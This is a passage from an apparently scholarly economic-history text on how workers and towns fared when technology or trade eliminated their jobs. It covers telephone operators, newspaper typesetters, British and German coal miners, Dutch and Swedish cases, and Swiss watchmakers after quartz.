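Mechanising a town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city would save only a hundredth as much, and the company would still have to pay for new equipment. By 1940 AT&T and its rivals had wholly or partly mechanised 98% of the fifty largest cities in the study but only 7% of those outside the top 500. The Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed the work further. AT&T's monopoly may have mattered too, but mechanisation also took decades where the state ran the telephones, lasting from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

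The long wait before the cutover helped AT&T reduce its staff through attrition. Turnover among operators was as high as 40% a year, according to company memos. At that rate, an exchange with 1,000 operators that stopped hiring permanent staff when preparations began would still have 360 of them after two years and 216 after three. AT&T's engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators, so in principle attrition could achieve nearly all of this reduction, with temporary workers filling the gaps until the cutover. In practice, the newest recruits left fastest. The women who had made a career of the job were the most likely to remain, so layoffs could still hurt them badly.

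Census figures show the same pattern nationally. The number of operators in the telephone industry fell from about 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940. The number of young, white, American-born women among them fell by more, from roughly 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators grew. The occupation had not yet peaked. According to ETHW, AT&T had more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s, when customers were making far more calls and still needed help with long-distance ones. Individual operators could therefore lose their jobs overnight, even though the occupation took decades to disappear.

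### What computers took from typesetters

Typesetters, whom American newspapers usually called printers, had far less reason to leave. Their main machine was the Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886. Its ninety keys were arranged by letter frequency, unlike a typewriter's, and each released a small brass mould. The operator decided where to break the line and hyphenate, and the machine cast the line in hot metal. Other printers arranged the lines into pages, reading the type upside down. Apprenticeships in this highly specific skill commonly lasted six years.

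The Linotype had itself replaced the skill of setting type by hand. The International Typographical Union (ITU), the printers' union, accepted the machine in the 1890s but insisted that its trained members run it. This worked well because newspapers were growing quickly and soon needed more printers than before. The union hoped to control later machines in the same way.

Computer typesetting removed the skill in stages. From the early 1950s, typists at many newspapers used an ordinary keyboard to punch paper tape that drove a Linotype automatically. In the 1960s, computers began to decide line breaks and hyphens. Photographic typesetting then replaced hot metal, and printers pasted strips of paper onto a page. In the 1970s, reporters began to write on screens connected to the typesetting system, so nobody needed to retype their stories.

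Printers could delay all this because a strong local union could stop a newspaper from publishing, and the paper lost its sales and advertising for each day it didn't appear. Some contracts required printers to set type for advertisements that had arrived ready to print, then melt down the unused type. Printers called this work "bogus" or "reproduce". Publishers thought it absurd, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that it did not violate the federal ban on payment for work not done.

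### New York: from a 114-day strike to jobs for life

On 8 December 1962, New York's printers struck four newspapers, and the owners of five others stopped publishing in support of the struck papers. Bertram Powers, who led the ITU's New York local, wanted higher pay, shorter hours and a say over automation. He also wanted the printers' contract to expire on the same date as the journalists', because the journalists had been settling first and setting the pattern for everyone else. The strike lasted 114 days. Publishers lost more than $100 million in revenue, and some 19,000 employees lost about $50 million in pay and benefits. The printers won raises and a 35-hour week, and allowed only limited use of punched tape.

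The victory did not make the printers' jobs safe. The *Mirror* closed in October 1963, and by 1967 only three of the city's seven main dailies were left. The strike was probably not the only cause, since television, the move to the suburbs and high costs had also weakened the papers. But printers at the closed papers lost their jobs because their employers went bankrupt or merged, while their union was still limiting the use of computers.

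By 1974 the new equipment was good enough for managers to set a newspaper themselves, and Powers decided to negotiate while publishers still valued the union's consent. The *Times* and the *Daily News* signed an eleven-year contract that let them introduce any typesetting technology. In return, they guaranteed work to about 1,800 printers until they died, retired or chose to leave. The *Washington Post* made a similar agreement with its several hundred printers that year. Papers in other cities did so too.

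The *New York Times* set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978 and taught its printers to use the new keyboards and paste up pages. The printers had guaranteed work and kept their wages, but their old skill lost its value. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn found the same loss among the London compositors she interviewed for *Brothers* (1983). Many disliked the new keyboards partly because they thought of typing as women's work.

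A guarantee of this kind becomes expensive when the work runs out. Suppose a printer of 50 earns $30,000 a year and has a guaranteed job until 65. Keeping him on without work would cost $450,000 over fifteen years, even without raises or benefits. Paying him $100,000 to leave would save the newspaper $350,000, and he might accept if he had a pension or another job in view. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why publishers kept offering buyouts as the remaining work shrank. The obligation could also last for decades, since a printer who was 25 in 1974 could have claimed work until he turned 65, in about 2014.

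Printers at the *Daily News* lost their lifetime job guarantees much sooner, because the paper went bankrupt in the early 1990s. About 170 of them still had guaranteed jobs at the time. A prospective buyer refused to take on the guarantees, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the company to reject the contract that contained them.

### Wapping, 1986

British printers had similar power over London's national newspapers until the mid-1980s. In 1978 the owners of *The Times* tried to introduce computer typesetting and offered to avoid compulsory redundancies, but the compositors' union would not let journalists type directly into the system. The owners shut the paper for almost a year, lost around £40 million and reopened without getting what they wanted.

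Rupert Murdoch's News International, which already owned the *Sun* and the *News of the World*, bought *The Times* in 1981. It built a new printing plant at Wapping in east London and secretly equipped it with computers, saying the plant was for a new evening paper. The company wanted a no-strike contract and full control over staffing, and it had little work for most of its existing printers. On 24 January 1986 about 5,500 production and clerical workers went on strike. The company dismissed them all and moved its four national papers to Wapping, where several hundred workers recruited with the help of the electricians' union ran the plant. Most journalists agreed to move too, after the company offered them £2,000 more a year and private health insurance.

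News International dismissed the workers while they were on strike. British law at the time generally allowed an employer to dismiss everyone on strike without giving redundancy pay or facing claims for unfair dismissal, and the company's lawyers had advised that this would be the cheapest course. The strikers could not stop production, and lorries took the papers past the pickets every night. In the spring of 1986 the company offered about £50 million in compensation, or about £9,000 each, which the strikers voted down. Courts seized the funds of one of the print unions for unlawful action. The unions gave up in February 1987, after more than a thousand arrests. The workers received compensation on roughly the terms they had refused but did not get their jobs back.

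By moving to Wapping, News International avoided a long wait for its printers to retire. The move also allowed other London publishers to demand more of the unions. Within about three years, the other national papers had brought in similar technology, mostly through negotiated redundancies that the unions were now too weak to refuse.

### What made the job guarantees possible

Computers threatened the same skill in both cases, but the New York printers were in a much better position in 1974 than the Wapping strikers were twelve years later, mainly because publishers could not produce a paper without them. American printers did not always have that power. In Portland, Oregon, two newspapers kept publishing through a strike that began in 1959 over new printing-plate machinery, and the unions gave up in 1965, having won nothing. The *Washington Post* missed only one day when its press operators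 struck in October 1975, a year after it had promised its printers jobs for life. If Powers and his Washington counterparts had waited a few more years, they might have had much less bargaining power.

Publishers also needed savings large enough to share. A profitable paper that expected to eliminate hundreds of jobs could afford to keep paying the people who held them, but a failing one could not, so publishers objected to copying the New York terms everywhere. They argued that a guarantee committed them to decades of wages for people with little to do, even if advertising fell, and that it rewarded workers for having blocked better methods. The complaint had some merit, but publishers had signed because the alternative was more years of hot metal or another long strike.

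The Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and many office staff, did not want printers to claim the new keyboards, while the ITU saw reporters' typing as a transfer of its members' work. Press operators feared that they would be next. When New York's publishers tried to reduce the number of people on each press in 1978, the operators struck for 88 days. They too settled for guaranteed jobs and cuts through attrition.

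People who had hoped to enter the trade got nothing. Newspapers stopped taking apprentices, much as AT&T had stopped hiring young operators, and in both cases part of the loss fell on people who had spent little time learning the skill. Without recruits, the union lost members every year. The ITU had more than 100,000 members in the 1960s but only around 40,000 still working when it merged into the Communications Workers of America at the end of 1986.

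The guarantees also separated the printers from their colleagues. When nine of the ten unions at the *Daily News* went on strike in October 1990, the printers stayed at work because they did not want to risk their guaranteed jobs.

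## Coal miners and their towns, 1957–2018

Lifetime job guarantees suited newspapers, which kept publishing after they stopped needing typesetters. A closed coal mine has no other jobs for its miners, and many mining villages had no other large employer. In 1957 Britain and West Germany each had more than 600,000 people in coal mining, many of them in places that existed only because of the pits. Britain closed most of its remaining mines in the ten years after 1984, while Germany kept some open until December 2018. This allows a rare comparison between a fast and a slow closure of the same industry.

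### The same pace until the 1980s

From the late 1950s, oil and cheap imported coal took customers away from the mines in both countries. Dreher (2019), in *Das war der deutsche Steinkohlenbergbau*, dates the first idle shifts in German pits to 1958, two years after output peaked. The two workforces then shrank almost in step for more than twenty years:

| Year | Britain: workers (thousands) | Average yearly fall since previous row | Germany: workers (thousands) | Average yearly fall since previous row |
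|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 710 | – | 607 | – |
| 1960 | 607 | 5% | 490 | 7% |
| 1970 | 296 | 7% | 253 | 6% |
| 1980 | 233 | 2% | 187 | 3% |
| 1990 | 65 | 12% | 130 | 4% |
| 2000 | 9 | – | 58 | 8% |
| 2018 | almost none | – | 4 | 14% |

The British figures come from ministers' answers to Parliament, in Hansard (2004) for 1957, 1960 and 2000 and in Hansard (1994) for 1970 to 1990. The British count changed in the 1990s to include contractors, so the table gives no rate for that decade. Wehling's *Bergbaureviere und Strukturwandel* gives the German figures for 1960 and 2000, and Agora Energiewende's *Direkt Beschäftigte im Braun- und Steinkohlesektor zum Ende des Jahres 2018* gives the 2018 figure. The other German figures come from the German coal industry's statistics.

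Employment in British coal fell by an average of 8.5% a year between 1964 and 1970, then by 3.4% a year until the miners' strike of 1984–85. Many accounts describe the whole decline before the strike as gradual, but the yearly figures fit that description only from 1970. After the strike the rate of decline reached 19% a year, and the workforce fell from 171,000 in March 1985 to 110,000 two years later and 32,000 in 1993. Although the percentage decline was slower in the 1960s, the industry lost about 35,000 jobs a year between 1964 and 1970, twice as many per year as between 1985 and 1993.

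The earlier losses seem to have done less lasting damage, mainly because miners could find other work. British unemployment was around 2% for most of the 1960s, and the National Coal Board, the state company that ran the mines, still needed men in Yorkshire and Nottinghamshire and paid miners from Scotland and Durham to move there. But nobody tracked the earnings of miners displaced in the 1960s as researchers later did for the 1980s, so some of the harm may have gone unrecorded. Some villages did suffer. Durham's county council had decided in 1951 to put no new investment into more than a hundred of them.

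### Britain after the strike

The miners' strike began in March 1984 over plans to close 20 pits and a leaked list of more than 70 others. The miners went back to work a year later without winning any concessions. *Mining closure, gender and employment reallocations* (Aragón, Rud and Toews, 2015) reports that 55 mines, about a third of the total, closed in 1985 and 1986. Only 26 were left when the government privatised the industry in 1994.

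For most of this period the Coal Board made few compulsory redundancies. It offered men at a closing pit either a transfer or a lump sum. From 1984 the lump sum for men under 50 was £1,000 per year of service, while older men could receive weekly payments until pension age. The choice was constrained, because the pit a man transferred to might be the next to close. But a man with twenty years' service received about £20,000, enough to pay off many mortgages, and the Board had plenty of volunteers.

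Many of those who took the money never worked again. Invalidity benefit, which became incapacity benefit in 1995, paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require claimants to look for work. A doctor had to certify claimants as unfit, which was often easy to justify after years of dust and heavy lifting. This also suited ministers, because these men did not appear in the unemployment figures.

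Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill, of Sheffield Hallam University, worked out where the men had gone by what they call labour-market accounting. They defined the coalfields as the wards where at least 10% of employed men worked in coal in 1981. If *L* is the number of coal jobs lost and *N* the natural growth in the number of working-age men, then

$$L + N = \Delta J + \Delta C + M + \Delta U + \Delta S + \Delta I$$

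The terms on the right are the increases in men's other local jobs (*J*), net commuting out of the area (*C*), recorded unemployment (*U*), places on government schemes (*S*) and men outside the labour force (*I*), together with net migration out (*M*). Unemployment need not rise if enough men move away or stop looking for work. That is roughly what happened between 1981 and 1991. Fewer people were claiming unemployment benefit in the coalfields in the mid-1990s than ten years earlier.

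In 1995 Times Higher Education reported an estimate that the real rate of male unemployment in pit villages could be 30%, when the official rate was 10% to 15%. The higher figure includes men who were permanently sick, had retired early or were on government training schemes. Some of them were too ill to work anywhere and some were glad to stop, so the 30% is better read as a measure of how many men were without jobs than as a count of jobseekers. *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) found that men's employment had recovered strongly by 2004, but not enough to make up for the jobs lost in coal.

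### What displaced miners earned

Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022), in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal*, used a survey of 1% of employees on British payrolls to follow individual miners. They identified 2,152 people aged 25 to 55 who left mining for the last time between 1979 and 1995, and matched each with a manual manufacturing worker of similar age, pay and location. They compared the two groups' earnings over fifteen years.

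| Displaced miners included | Earnings loss in first year | Loss after 15 years | Total loss, in years of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in work at the time | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Those who returned to work within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| Everyone, counting those without recorded pay as earning nothing | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

The totals discount later losses by 5% a year. Lower wages account for almost two-thirds of the largest total and time out of work for the rest, so even miners who found new jobs lost earnings. The losses are far larger than those in most studies of mass layoffs. Some of the difference may arise because miners' pay had included a premium for danger and gains won by a strong union, which no other local employer would match. The survey also did not cover the self-employed, so miners who had set up on their own appear in the last row as earning nothing.

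Rud and colleagues put the largest loss at around £100,000 in 2000 prices, which implies about £65,000 for the smallest. A £20,000 redundancy payment in 1985 was worth roughly £36,000 in the same prices, so by this rough estimate it replaced between a third and just over half of what a miner with twenty years' service could expect to lose. Benefits and early pensions covered some of the rest. A younger man with five years' service had much less to fall back on.

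Miners struggled to replace their jobs as well as their pay. Studies cited by Rud and colleagues show that only about 30% of people recorded as miners in 1981 had jobs in 1991, while around half were permanently sick or had retired early. Miners were also less likely to move away than displaced workers in similarly specialised trades such as metal manufacturing.

### Women who had never worked in a mine

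Miners who found work often took jobs that women would otherwise have held. Aragón and colleagues studied this by linking the closure dates of 211 mines in England and Wales to the censuses of 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare 53 districts that had mines in 1981 with 121 nearby districts that had none.

Each closure removed about 1,000 men's jobs in mining and related industries and reduced the district's population by about 0.5%. For each mine closed, the number of men working in manufacturing rose by about 2.2% and the number of women fell by about 1.5%. Factories probably hired more men because miners looking for work pushed down men's wages. Employment in services also shifted towards men, though the number of women working there did not clearly fall. By 2011, some twenty years after most of the closures, the former mining districts still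 had about 12% fewer women in manufacturing than expected from the comparison.

The study has only one census from before the closures, so there is no way to check from its data whether the two groups of districts were already on different trends. But the results were similar when Aragón and colleagues compared mining districts only with each other, using differences in when their pits closed. The published version, *Resource shocks, employment, and gender* (Aragón, Rud and Toews, 2018), reports the same pattern and a fall in wages.

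### Regeneration and the coalfields today

Help for the coalfields came through many small programmes. The Coal Board set up a job-creation agency in 1984, and many mining districts qualified for regional aid and later for European funds. A national programme to clean up old colliery sites followed in the mid-1990s, along with a trust to pay for community projects. These programmes retrained workers, lent to small firms, built roads and covered spoil heaps with grass. Most of the money arrived after the pits had shut, when many miners had already stopped looking for work.

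*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) gives the fullest account of the results. The former coalfields have 5.7 million residents and gained 220,000 jobs between 2012 and 2022. Warehouses now employ more than 175,000 people there, nearly as many as coal did just before the strike. But there are only 57 employee jobs for every 100 residents of working age, compared with 75 nationally, and full-time workers earn 6% to 7% less per hour than the national average.

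Official unemployment in the former coalfields was 3.7% in 2023, slightly below the national rate, but 11.3% of working-age residents were on incapacity benefits, compared with 8.1% nationally. Fothergill and his colleagues at Sheffield Hallam count some of these claimants as hidden unemployed. They estimate how many by comparing local claim rates with those in parts of Britain near full employment and adjusting for differences in health. This raises their estimate of unemployment in 2022 to 7.3% in the coalfields and 5.8% in Britain as a whole. Almost all the former miners had reached pension age by then. As older claimants retired, less healthy people who had lost out on scarce jobs, many of them women, took their place.

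A trust that funds coalfield projects commissioned the 2024 study, and the study's conclusions have critics. In *Whatever happened to all those miners?*, Ormerod argues that of the 29 local authority areas where mining provided more than a tenth of jobs in 1983, only a handful remain scarred. Both views can be right, because a local authority may contain a growing town and a pit village that never recovered. Fothergill and colleagues themselves find that combined hidden and recorded unemployment is slightly higher in the big regional cities than in the coalfields. They also describe Aylesham, an isolated pit village in Kent that has largely recovered, and three others, including Grimethorpe in Yorkshire, that have not.

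### How Germany avoided compulsory layoffs

At first, German companies closed pits one by one with little coordination, and a miner whose employer shut down had to ask another company for work. After large protests and a recession in 1966–67, the federal government pressed 26 companies to merge their Ruhr mines into one, Ruhrkohle AG, later called RAG. The same employer then ran both the pits that were closing and the pits that still needed men, so it could stop recruiting at one mine and fill the vacancies with miners from another a bus ride away. Britain's mines also had a single owner, but transfers were harder there because Durham and Nottinghamshire are more than a hundred miles apart.

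Miners can transfer to other pits only while some remain open, so the policy also relied on early retirement. From the early 1970s, the federal and state governments financed a payment that supported miners for up to five years until they qualified for a miners' pension. Men who worked underground could leave at 50.

Early retirement lets a company shrink faster without layoffs. Suppose a company's workers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60 and it stops hiring. If they all leave at 60, running down the workforce takes forty years. If they leave at 50, a quarter can go at once and the rest within thirty years. Some workers will also quit, which shortens the process further. In practice RAG went on taking apprentices for many years, partly because the Ruhr had few other places for them to train, so it could not shrink this quickly.

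The mines lost money throughout and relied on subsidies. Weberink (2018) describes the central arrangement, a contract that the coal and electricity industries signed in April 1980, during the second oil crisis. Power companies agreed to buy large amounts of German coal for years ahead, and government grants covered much of the difference between its price and that of other fuels. Households paid for the grants through a surcharge on their electricity bills until the Constitutional Court struck it down in 1994, after which the federal and state budgets paid. Wehling notes that the purpose of the subsidies shifted from securing energy supplies to protecting jobs.

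In 2007 the federal government, the two coal states, RAG and the miners' union agreed to end subsidised mining in 2018, when a miner then aged 39 would be 50. The workforce shrank by about 14% a year between 2000 and 2018, nearly as fast as in Britain after the strike, but RAG avoided compulsory layoffs. Van de Loo and Sitte (2018) surveyed the industry in its final year and described output as falling according to plan.

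### What the money bought

Wehling puts the subsidies between 1960 and 1996 at DM 170 billion, about €87 billion. This averages about DM 20,000 per mine worker per year. The cost per worker rose as the mines went deeper and world coal prices fell. By the mid-1990s it was around DM 100,000 a year per remaining worker, more than most of them earned. The subsidies continued until 2018.

Governments also tried to make the Ruhr less dependent on coal. The region had no university in 1960, although more than five million people lived there. Bochum's opened in 1965, and Dortmund, Essen, Duisburg and Hagen got theirs over the next ten years. The Ruhr's universities and colleges now have more than 250,000 students. Opel opened a car factory on former colliery land in Bochum in 1962. It employed around 20,000 people at its height and closed in 2014, so some families lost jobs first in mining and then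 in car manufacturing.

None of this gave the region full employment. Unemployment in the Ruhr reached about 15% in the late 1980s and was still around 9% in 2018, when the national rate was about 5%. In Gelsenkirchen, once one of the largest coal towns in Europe, it was above 12%. Steelmaking was shrinking too, so it is hard to say how much of this unemployment was due to coal. *Future Technology Hubs or Backwater?* (2020) partly separates the two effects, using records of all German workers and workplaces and the closure of mines between 1975 and 2017. It finds that lost mining jobs led to very large further losses in services and throughout local manufacturing, especially in steel. RAG's miners kept their incomes, but workers at its suppliers and customers did not have this protection.

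### Dutch Limburg: state jobs for a mining district

The Netherlands closed its mines faster than either. In December 1965 the economics minister, Joop den Uyl, went to Heerlen, in the southern province of Limburg, and announced that the state mines would close because gas from the north and imported fuels had made them uneconomic. He promised that new jobs would come before the mines closed. The mines employed about 45,000 people, and the last one closed nine years after the announcement.

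The Dutch government helped the carmaker DAF build a factory at Born, which opened in 1967. It also moved part of the national statistics office and the civil servants' pension fund to Heerlen, and Maastricht got a university in 1976. The state mining company, DSM, had made chemicals from coal for decades and became a chemicals company. It was one of the more successful companies at repositioning itself in a declining industry.

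The new jobs were fewer than the old ones and of a different kind. An office that needed statisticians and clerks had little work for a 45-year-old face worker, though it might employ his daughter. The eastern half of the mining district, around Heerlen and Kerkrade, did worse than the western half, which had the chemical works and the car factory. Many former miners went onto the generous disability benefit that the Netherlands had introduced in 1967. Den Uyl made his promise when the country was short of workers, but the last pits closed just after the 1973 oil crisis, when companies that might have come to Limburg had stopped expanding.

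### Swedish miners and shipyard workers

Sweden in the 1980s provides better evidence on whether intensive help works. The state iron-ore company LKAB cut jobs at its mines in the far north in 1983, and the Uddevalla shipyard on the west coast closed in 1985. Both groups of workers received special labour-market programmes that went well beyond what Sweden usually provided, and the government helped Volvo build a car factory in Uddevalla.

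Ohlsson and Storrie (2012), in *Long-term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden*, followed these workers in official registers until 1999. The study compared them with a large sample of people who had lost their jobs in plant closures in 1987–88 and received only the ordinary support. In the long run, the miners and shipyard workers had higher employment and earnings, and their unemployment was no higher. The result is encouraging for miners in a remote region, and it lasted through Sweden's severe recession of the early 1990s.

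Workers in the special programmes may still have been harmed by losing their jobs. They did better than Swedes who lost their jobs in closures in 1987, but Eliason and Storrie (2006), in *Lasting or latent scars?*, found that this comparison group had lower earnings and a weaker position in the labour market over the years to 1999. The two groups also lost their jobs in different years and places, which the estimates can adjust for only partly. Because the programmes combined several kinds of help, the comparison does not show which of them made the difference.

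### Did slowness help?

Closing mines slowly clearly helped German miners, because it let more of them work until they were old enough to retire. The displaced British miners in Rud and colleagues' sample were 41 on average, too young even for Germany's early retirement scheme. If Britain had spread its closures over another ten years, a typical miner could have worked until he was 50 and then retired. Britain in effect retired a large part of its mining workforce anyway, through incapacity benefits, but without a plan and on lower incomes.

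A slow decline alone would not have protected workers. Lancashire's weaving towns suffered badly between the wars even though cotton jobs disappeared slowly. The last phase of German mining was much faster in percentage terms but led to no compulsory layoffs, because RAG knew the closing date eleven years ahead and could offer almost everyone a transfer or a pension. Sweden's cutbacks were sudden, but extra help still improved workers' outcomes. Advance notice and money can evidently offset some of the harm from a faster decline. None of the cases here is a slow closure that protected workers cheaply.

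The wider labour market probably mattered at least as much as the pace of job loss. Britain lost twice as many mining jobs a year in the late 1960s as after the strike, but unemployment was around 2% in the first period and often above 10% in the second. Limburg shows the risk of relying on a strong labour market, which may weaken before the closures end. Economists have since built models of how far a government should slow an industry's decline when displaced workers need time to find other jobs.

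The case for a slow decline is much weaker for towns. The Ruhr had decades to prepare, new universities and enormous subsidies, yet its unemployment rate was still nearly twice the national rate when its last pit closed. Many German economists concluded that the subsidies had made things worse by keeping workers, land and political attention in an industry without a future. Gernot Grabher argued in 1993 that close ties between the Ruhr's coal and steel companies, unions and politicians had locked the region into its old industries. Mining companies owned much of the best industrial land and for years refused to sell it to newcomers, who would have competed with them for workers. The OECD's *Learning from past and ongoing transitions* (2023) likewise advises governments to start planning before a closure and to avoid locking in failing businesses.

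Defenders of the subsidies can best reply that Britain ended its own and new industry was slow to arrive. Thirty years later the coalfields still had too few jobs, and many of the new ones were in warehouses. The objection that subsidies kept new industry out has more force for the 1960s, when companies like Opel were looking for sites and labour, than for the 1980s, when few employers were expanding in either country. It also applies more to subsidising coal than to paying miners. With subsidies at DM 100,000 per miner, the government could have closed pits sooner in the 1990s, paid the men their full wages until they retired, and had money left for the towns. It would still have had to find alternatives for the suppliers and for the school-leavers who were counting on RAG's apprenticeships.

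## Swiss watchmaking: collapse and repositioning, 1970–2026

Swiss watchmakers recovered from collapse by selling far fewer watches at much higher prices, an option coal towns did not have. Employment in the industry fell from almost 90,000 in 1970 to 34,000 in 1990, then rose to nearly 65,000 in 2025, which makes it the best-known example of repositioning. But most of the new jobs came decades after the losses and went to people other than those who had lost theirs.

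### How the state kept watch firms small

Watchmaking spread from Geneva into the Jura, a range of low mountains along the French border, where hundreds of workshops each made one or two parts. After the First World War, some firms began exporting loose parts for assembly abroad, which avoided customs duties but threatened jobs at home. Employers agreed in 1928 to restrict this trade, and the federal government gave their cartel legal force in 1934. After that, a watch company needed a licence to open, expand, move or change its products (Donzé, 2017, *From the Industrial District to the Global Firm*). A maker of silver cases could not switch to gold without one. Between 1937 and 1959, officials approved 88% of requests to expand but only 26% of requests to open a new company.

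Ministers feared that large city factories would encourage communism and strong unions. They told parliament in 1950 that small firms let people earn a living without leaving their villages. The policy kept the work dispersed but left many small places dependent on one industry. In Courtelary, a district in the canton of Bern, 56% of working people made watches in 1970, compared with about 3% nationally. That difference alone would give the district a Krugman index of at least 0.53.

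Donzé argues that the cartel kept uncompetitive firms in business and delayed mass production. The government phased out the licences between 1961 and 1971. Of the 537 watchmakers operating in 1960, 99 were left in 1990, and many had closed while world demand was still growing. The cartel can't be the whole explanation, because American watch companies had no such restrictions and most of them failed too.

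### Quartz, Asian factories and the franc

A mechanical watch keeps time with a spring and a swinging balance wheel, and has around a hundred small parts that workers must make and adjust. In a quartz watch, a battery makes a crystal vibrate 32,768 times a second and a circuit counts the vibrations. Quartz watches are more accurate and take much less skilled labour to make. Engineers in Neuchâtel built a quartz prototype in 1967, but the Japanese company Seiko sold the first quartz wristwatch in December 1969, for about the price of a car. By the end of the 1970s, a reliable quartz watch cost a small fraction of the price of a good mechanical one.

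Swiss exports peaked at 84 million watches in 1974 and fell to around 30 million by the early 1980s. Quartz watches were still expensive when the fall began, so other causes probably mattered more at first. The world economy was in recession, and Japanese factories had learned to mass-produce good mechanical watches. The franc also rose steeply, and much more than the yen, after fixed exchange rates broke down. A dollar bought about 4.3 francs in 1970 and 1.7 in 1980, so the price of a 100-franc watch rose from about $23 to $60 in the United States, which had taken 36% of Swiss watch exports. Quartz then made the losses permanent. Hong Kong's watch and clock industry grew from about 10,000 workers in 1970 to almost 50,000 in 1980, and by 1985 Japan exported three times as many watches as Switzerland.

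*Trade Competition and Migration* (Twinam, 2022) puts Swiss watch employment at almost 90,000 in 1970 and under 50,000 in 1980. The number of firms fell from 1,618 to 861 in that decade, and to 572 by 1990. Employers cut home workers by 79% in the 1970s, factory workers by 49% and managers by 18%. In the canton of Neuchâtel, watchmaking's share of all workers fell from 24% before the crisis to 11% by 1990.

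From 1970 to 1985 the industry lost a little over 6% of its jobs a year, about half the rate in British coal during the 1980s. Most of the losses came after 1974, when other employers were also cutting back. If the losses had been spread evenly over the period, attrition might have absorbed much of them.

Watch workers who kept their jobs also fell behind on pay. Men's average hourly pay rose by 132% across Swiss industry between 1970 and 1983, but by only 87% in watches and jewellery. Prices rose by about 88%, so men's real pay barely changed in watches and jewellery, while it grew by almost a quarter in industry as a whole.

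### How the watch towns shrank

Twinam identified 90 municipalities with substantial watchmaking before the crisis and compared their population growth since 1888 with that of 2,806 others. The difference-in-differences estimates adjust for each municipality's size and usual growth, and for other changes in its canton. Twinam also compared cantons, for which census samples give more detail about residents.

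| Decade | Gap in growth: watch municipalities and others (log points) | Gap in growth: most watch-dependent canton and one with no watchmaking (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| 1970s | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| 1980s | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 1990s | −0.06 | −0.01 (not significant) |

A gap of 0.12 log points means that watch municipalities ended the decade with about 12% fewer people, relative to other places, than they would otherwise have had. The three municipal gaps add up to a shortfall of roughly 24% by 2000. Watch municipalities had grown slightly faster than others before 1970, so the decline did not continue an older trend.

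Population losses in the watch cantons were greatest among people who could leave most easily. Between 1970 and 1980, the effect was more than twice as large for people aged 15 to 34 as for older people. The number of renters fell sharply relative to other cantons, while the number of homeowners barely changed. The number of people who had moved within the previous five years also fell sharply, as did the number of German speakers, though that result is less certain. These figures compare the size of each group at two censuses and do not follow individuals, so some of the fall reflects young people and newcomers who never arrived.

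### How many were moving to the suburbs?

Twinam also reports that the 90 municipalities lost almost 150,000 residents in the 1970s. This total greatly overstates the effect of the watch crisis, because only about 40,000 watch jobs disappeared in that decade. For the crisis to account for the whole decline, nearly four people would have had to leave for every job lost.

A few large cities account for much of the difference. The average population of the watch municipalities fell from 16,606 to 14,980, but the median fell only from 1,962 to 1,961. Geneva is among the 90, and Zurich must be too, because no set of 90 Swiss municipalities without it could have the standard deviation of 52,669 that Twinam gives for 1970. Zurich lost about 53,000 residents during the decade and Geneva about 17,000, together nearly half of the total loss across the 90 municipalities. Families were moving from both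 cities to the suburbs, as they were in much of Europe, and watchmaking provided only a tiny share of Zurich's jobs.

The estimate of 0.12 log points is more reliable because it gives a watchmaking village the same weight as Zurich. Short-distance moves still explain part of the estimate. Twinam found that 632 municipalities that made no watches but were in the same districts as watch towns grew slightly faster than municipalities elsewhere, probably because some watch workers had moved there.

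If everyone who left the watch towns had moved to nearby villages, however, the cantons would have kept their people. The canton estimate for the 1970s is about two-thirds of the municipal one, which suggests that many people left the region. This comparison is rough, because the canton estimate compares whole cantons by how much they depended on watchmaking, while the municipal estimate compares municipalities with and without the industry. In the 1990s, watch towns still lagged but their cantons did not, which suggests that people were choosing other places nearby.

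Departures shrank the main watch towns between 1970 and 1980. The population of La Chaux-de-Fonds fell from 42,347 to about 37,000, and Biel's fell from 64,333 to about 54,000. Across all the watch towns, the crisis probably led tens of thousands of people to leave or stay away.

### Why watch workers moved when others stay

Displaced workers often stay where they are, as Americans mostly did when Chinese imports closed their factories after 2000. Twinam offers three reasons why the Swiss case was different.

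Quartz watches took customers from the region's watch firms and benefited no other local industry. When a country opens to trade more broadly, some local employers get cheaper materials or new foreign customers and can hire people whom other firms lay off. Machine building was often the other large industry in the watch cantons, and part of it probably depended on selling equipment to watch firms.

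Other work was also scarce and far away. Twinam measures the concentration of employment with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of each sector's share of employment and approaches one as a single sector dominates. Across fourteen broad sectors, Neuchâtel scored 0.33 in 1970, compared with 0.14 for the average American metropolitan area. The largest cities in the Jura also made watches, and Bern was 42 miles by road from La Chaux-de-Fonds, too far for most people to commute.

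Twinam's remaining reason is that the workers were mobile. In 1970, 77% of them did not own their homes, 44% were under 35 and 36% had moved in the past five years. This may help to explain why the Swiss moved more than Americans, but Twinam's own figures show that watch workers were not unusually mobile for Switzerland. They were less likely than other Swiss workers to own their homes, but they were slightly older on average, and 47% of the other workers had moved in the past five years.

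Laid-off watchmakers also had other jobs to move to, which probably mattered as much as renting. Official unemployment in Switzerland stayed below 1% throughout the 1970s, far lower than in Britain when the pits closed in the 1980s.

### What softened the blow

Official unemployment stayed so low partly because foreigners left. Many had one-year or seasonal permits, which the authorities could decline to renew. The number of foreign residents fell from about 1.06 million in 1974 to under 900,000 in 1979, so Italy and Spain bore part of Switzerland's unemployment. In watchmaking, foreign citizens held about a fifth of the jobs in 1970, or some 18,000. That is less than half the number that disappeared by 1980, so foreigners' departure could absorb only part of the loss. Twinam also finds that, relative to other cantons, watch cantons lost citizens and non-citizens at similar rates in the 1970s.

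Only about a fifth of Swiss employees had unemployment insurance when the recession began. Voters approved compulsory insurance in 1976, but it took effect the following year, after many layoffs. More than half of watch workers were women, so the unemployment figures probably understate job losses, as they did in Lancashire.

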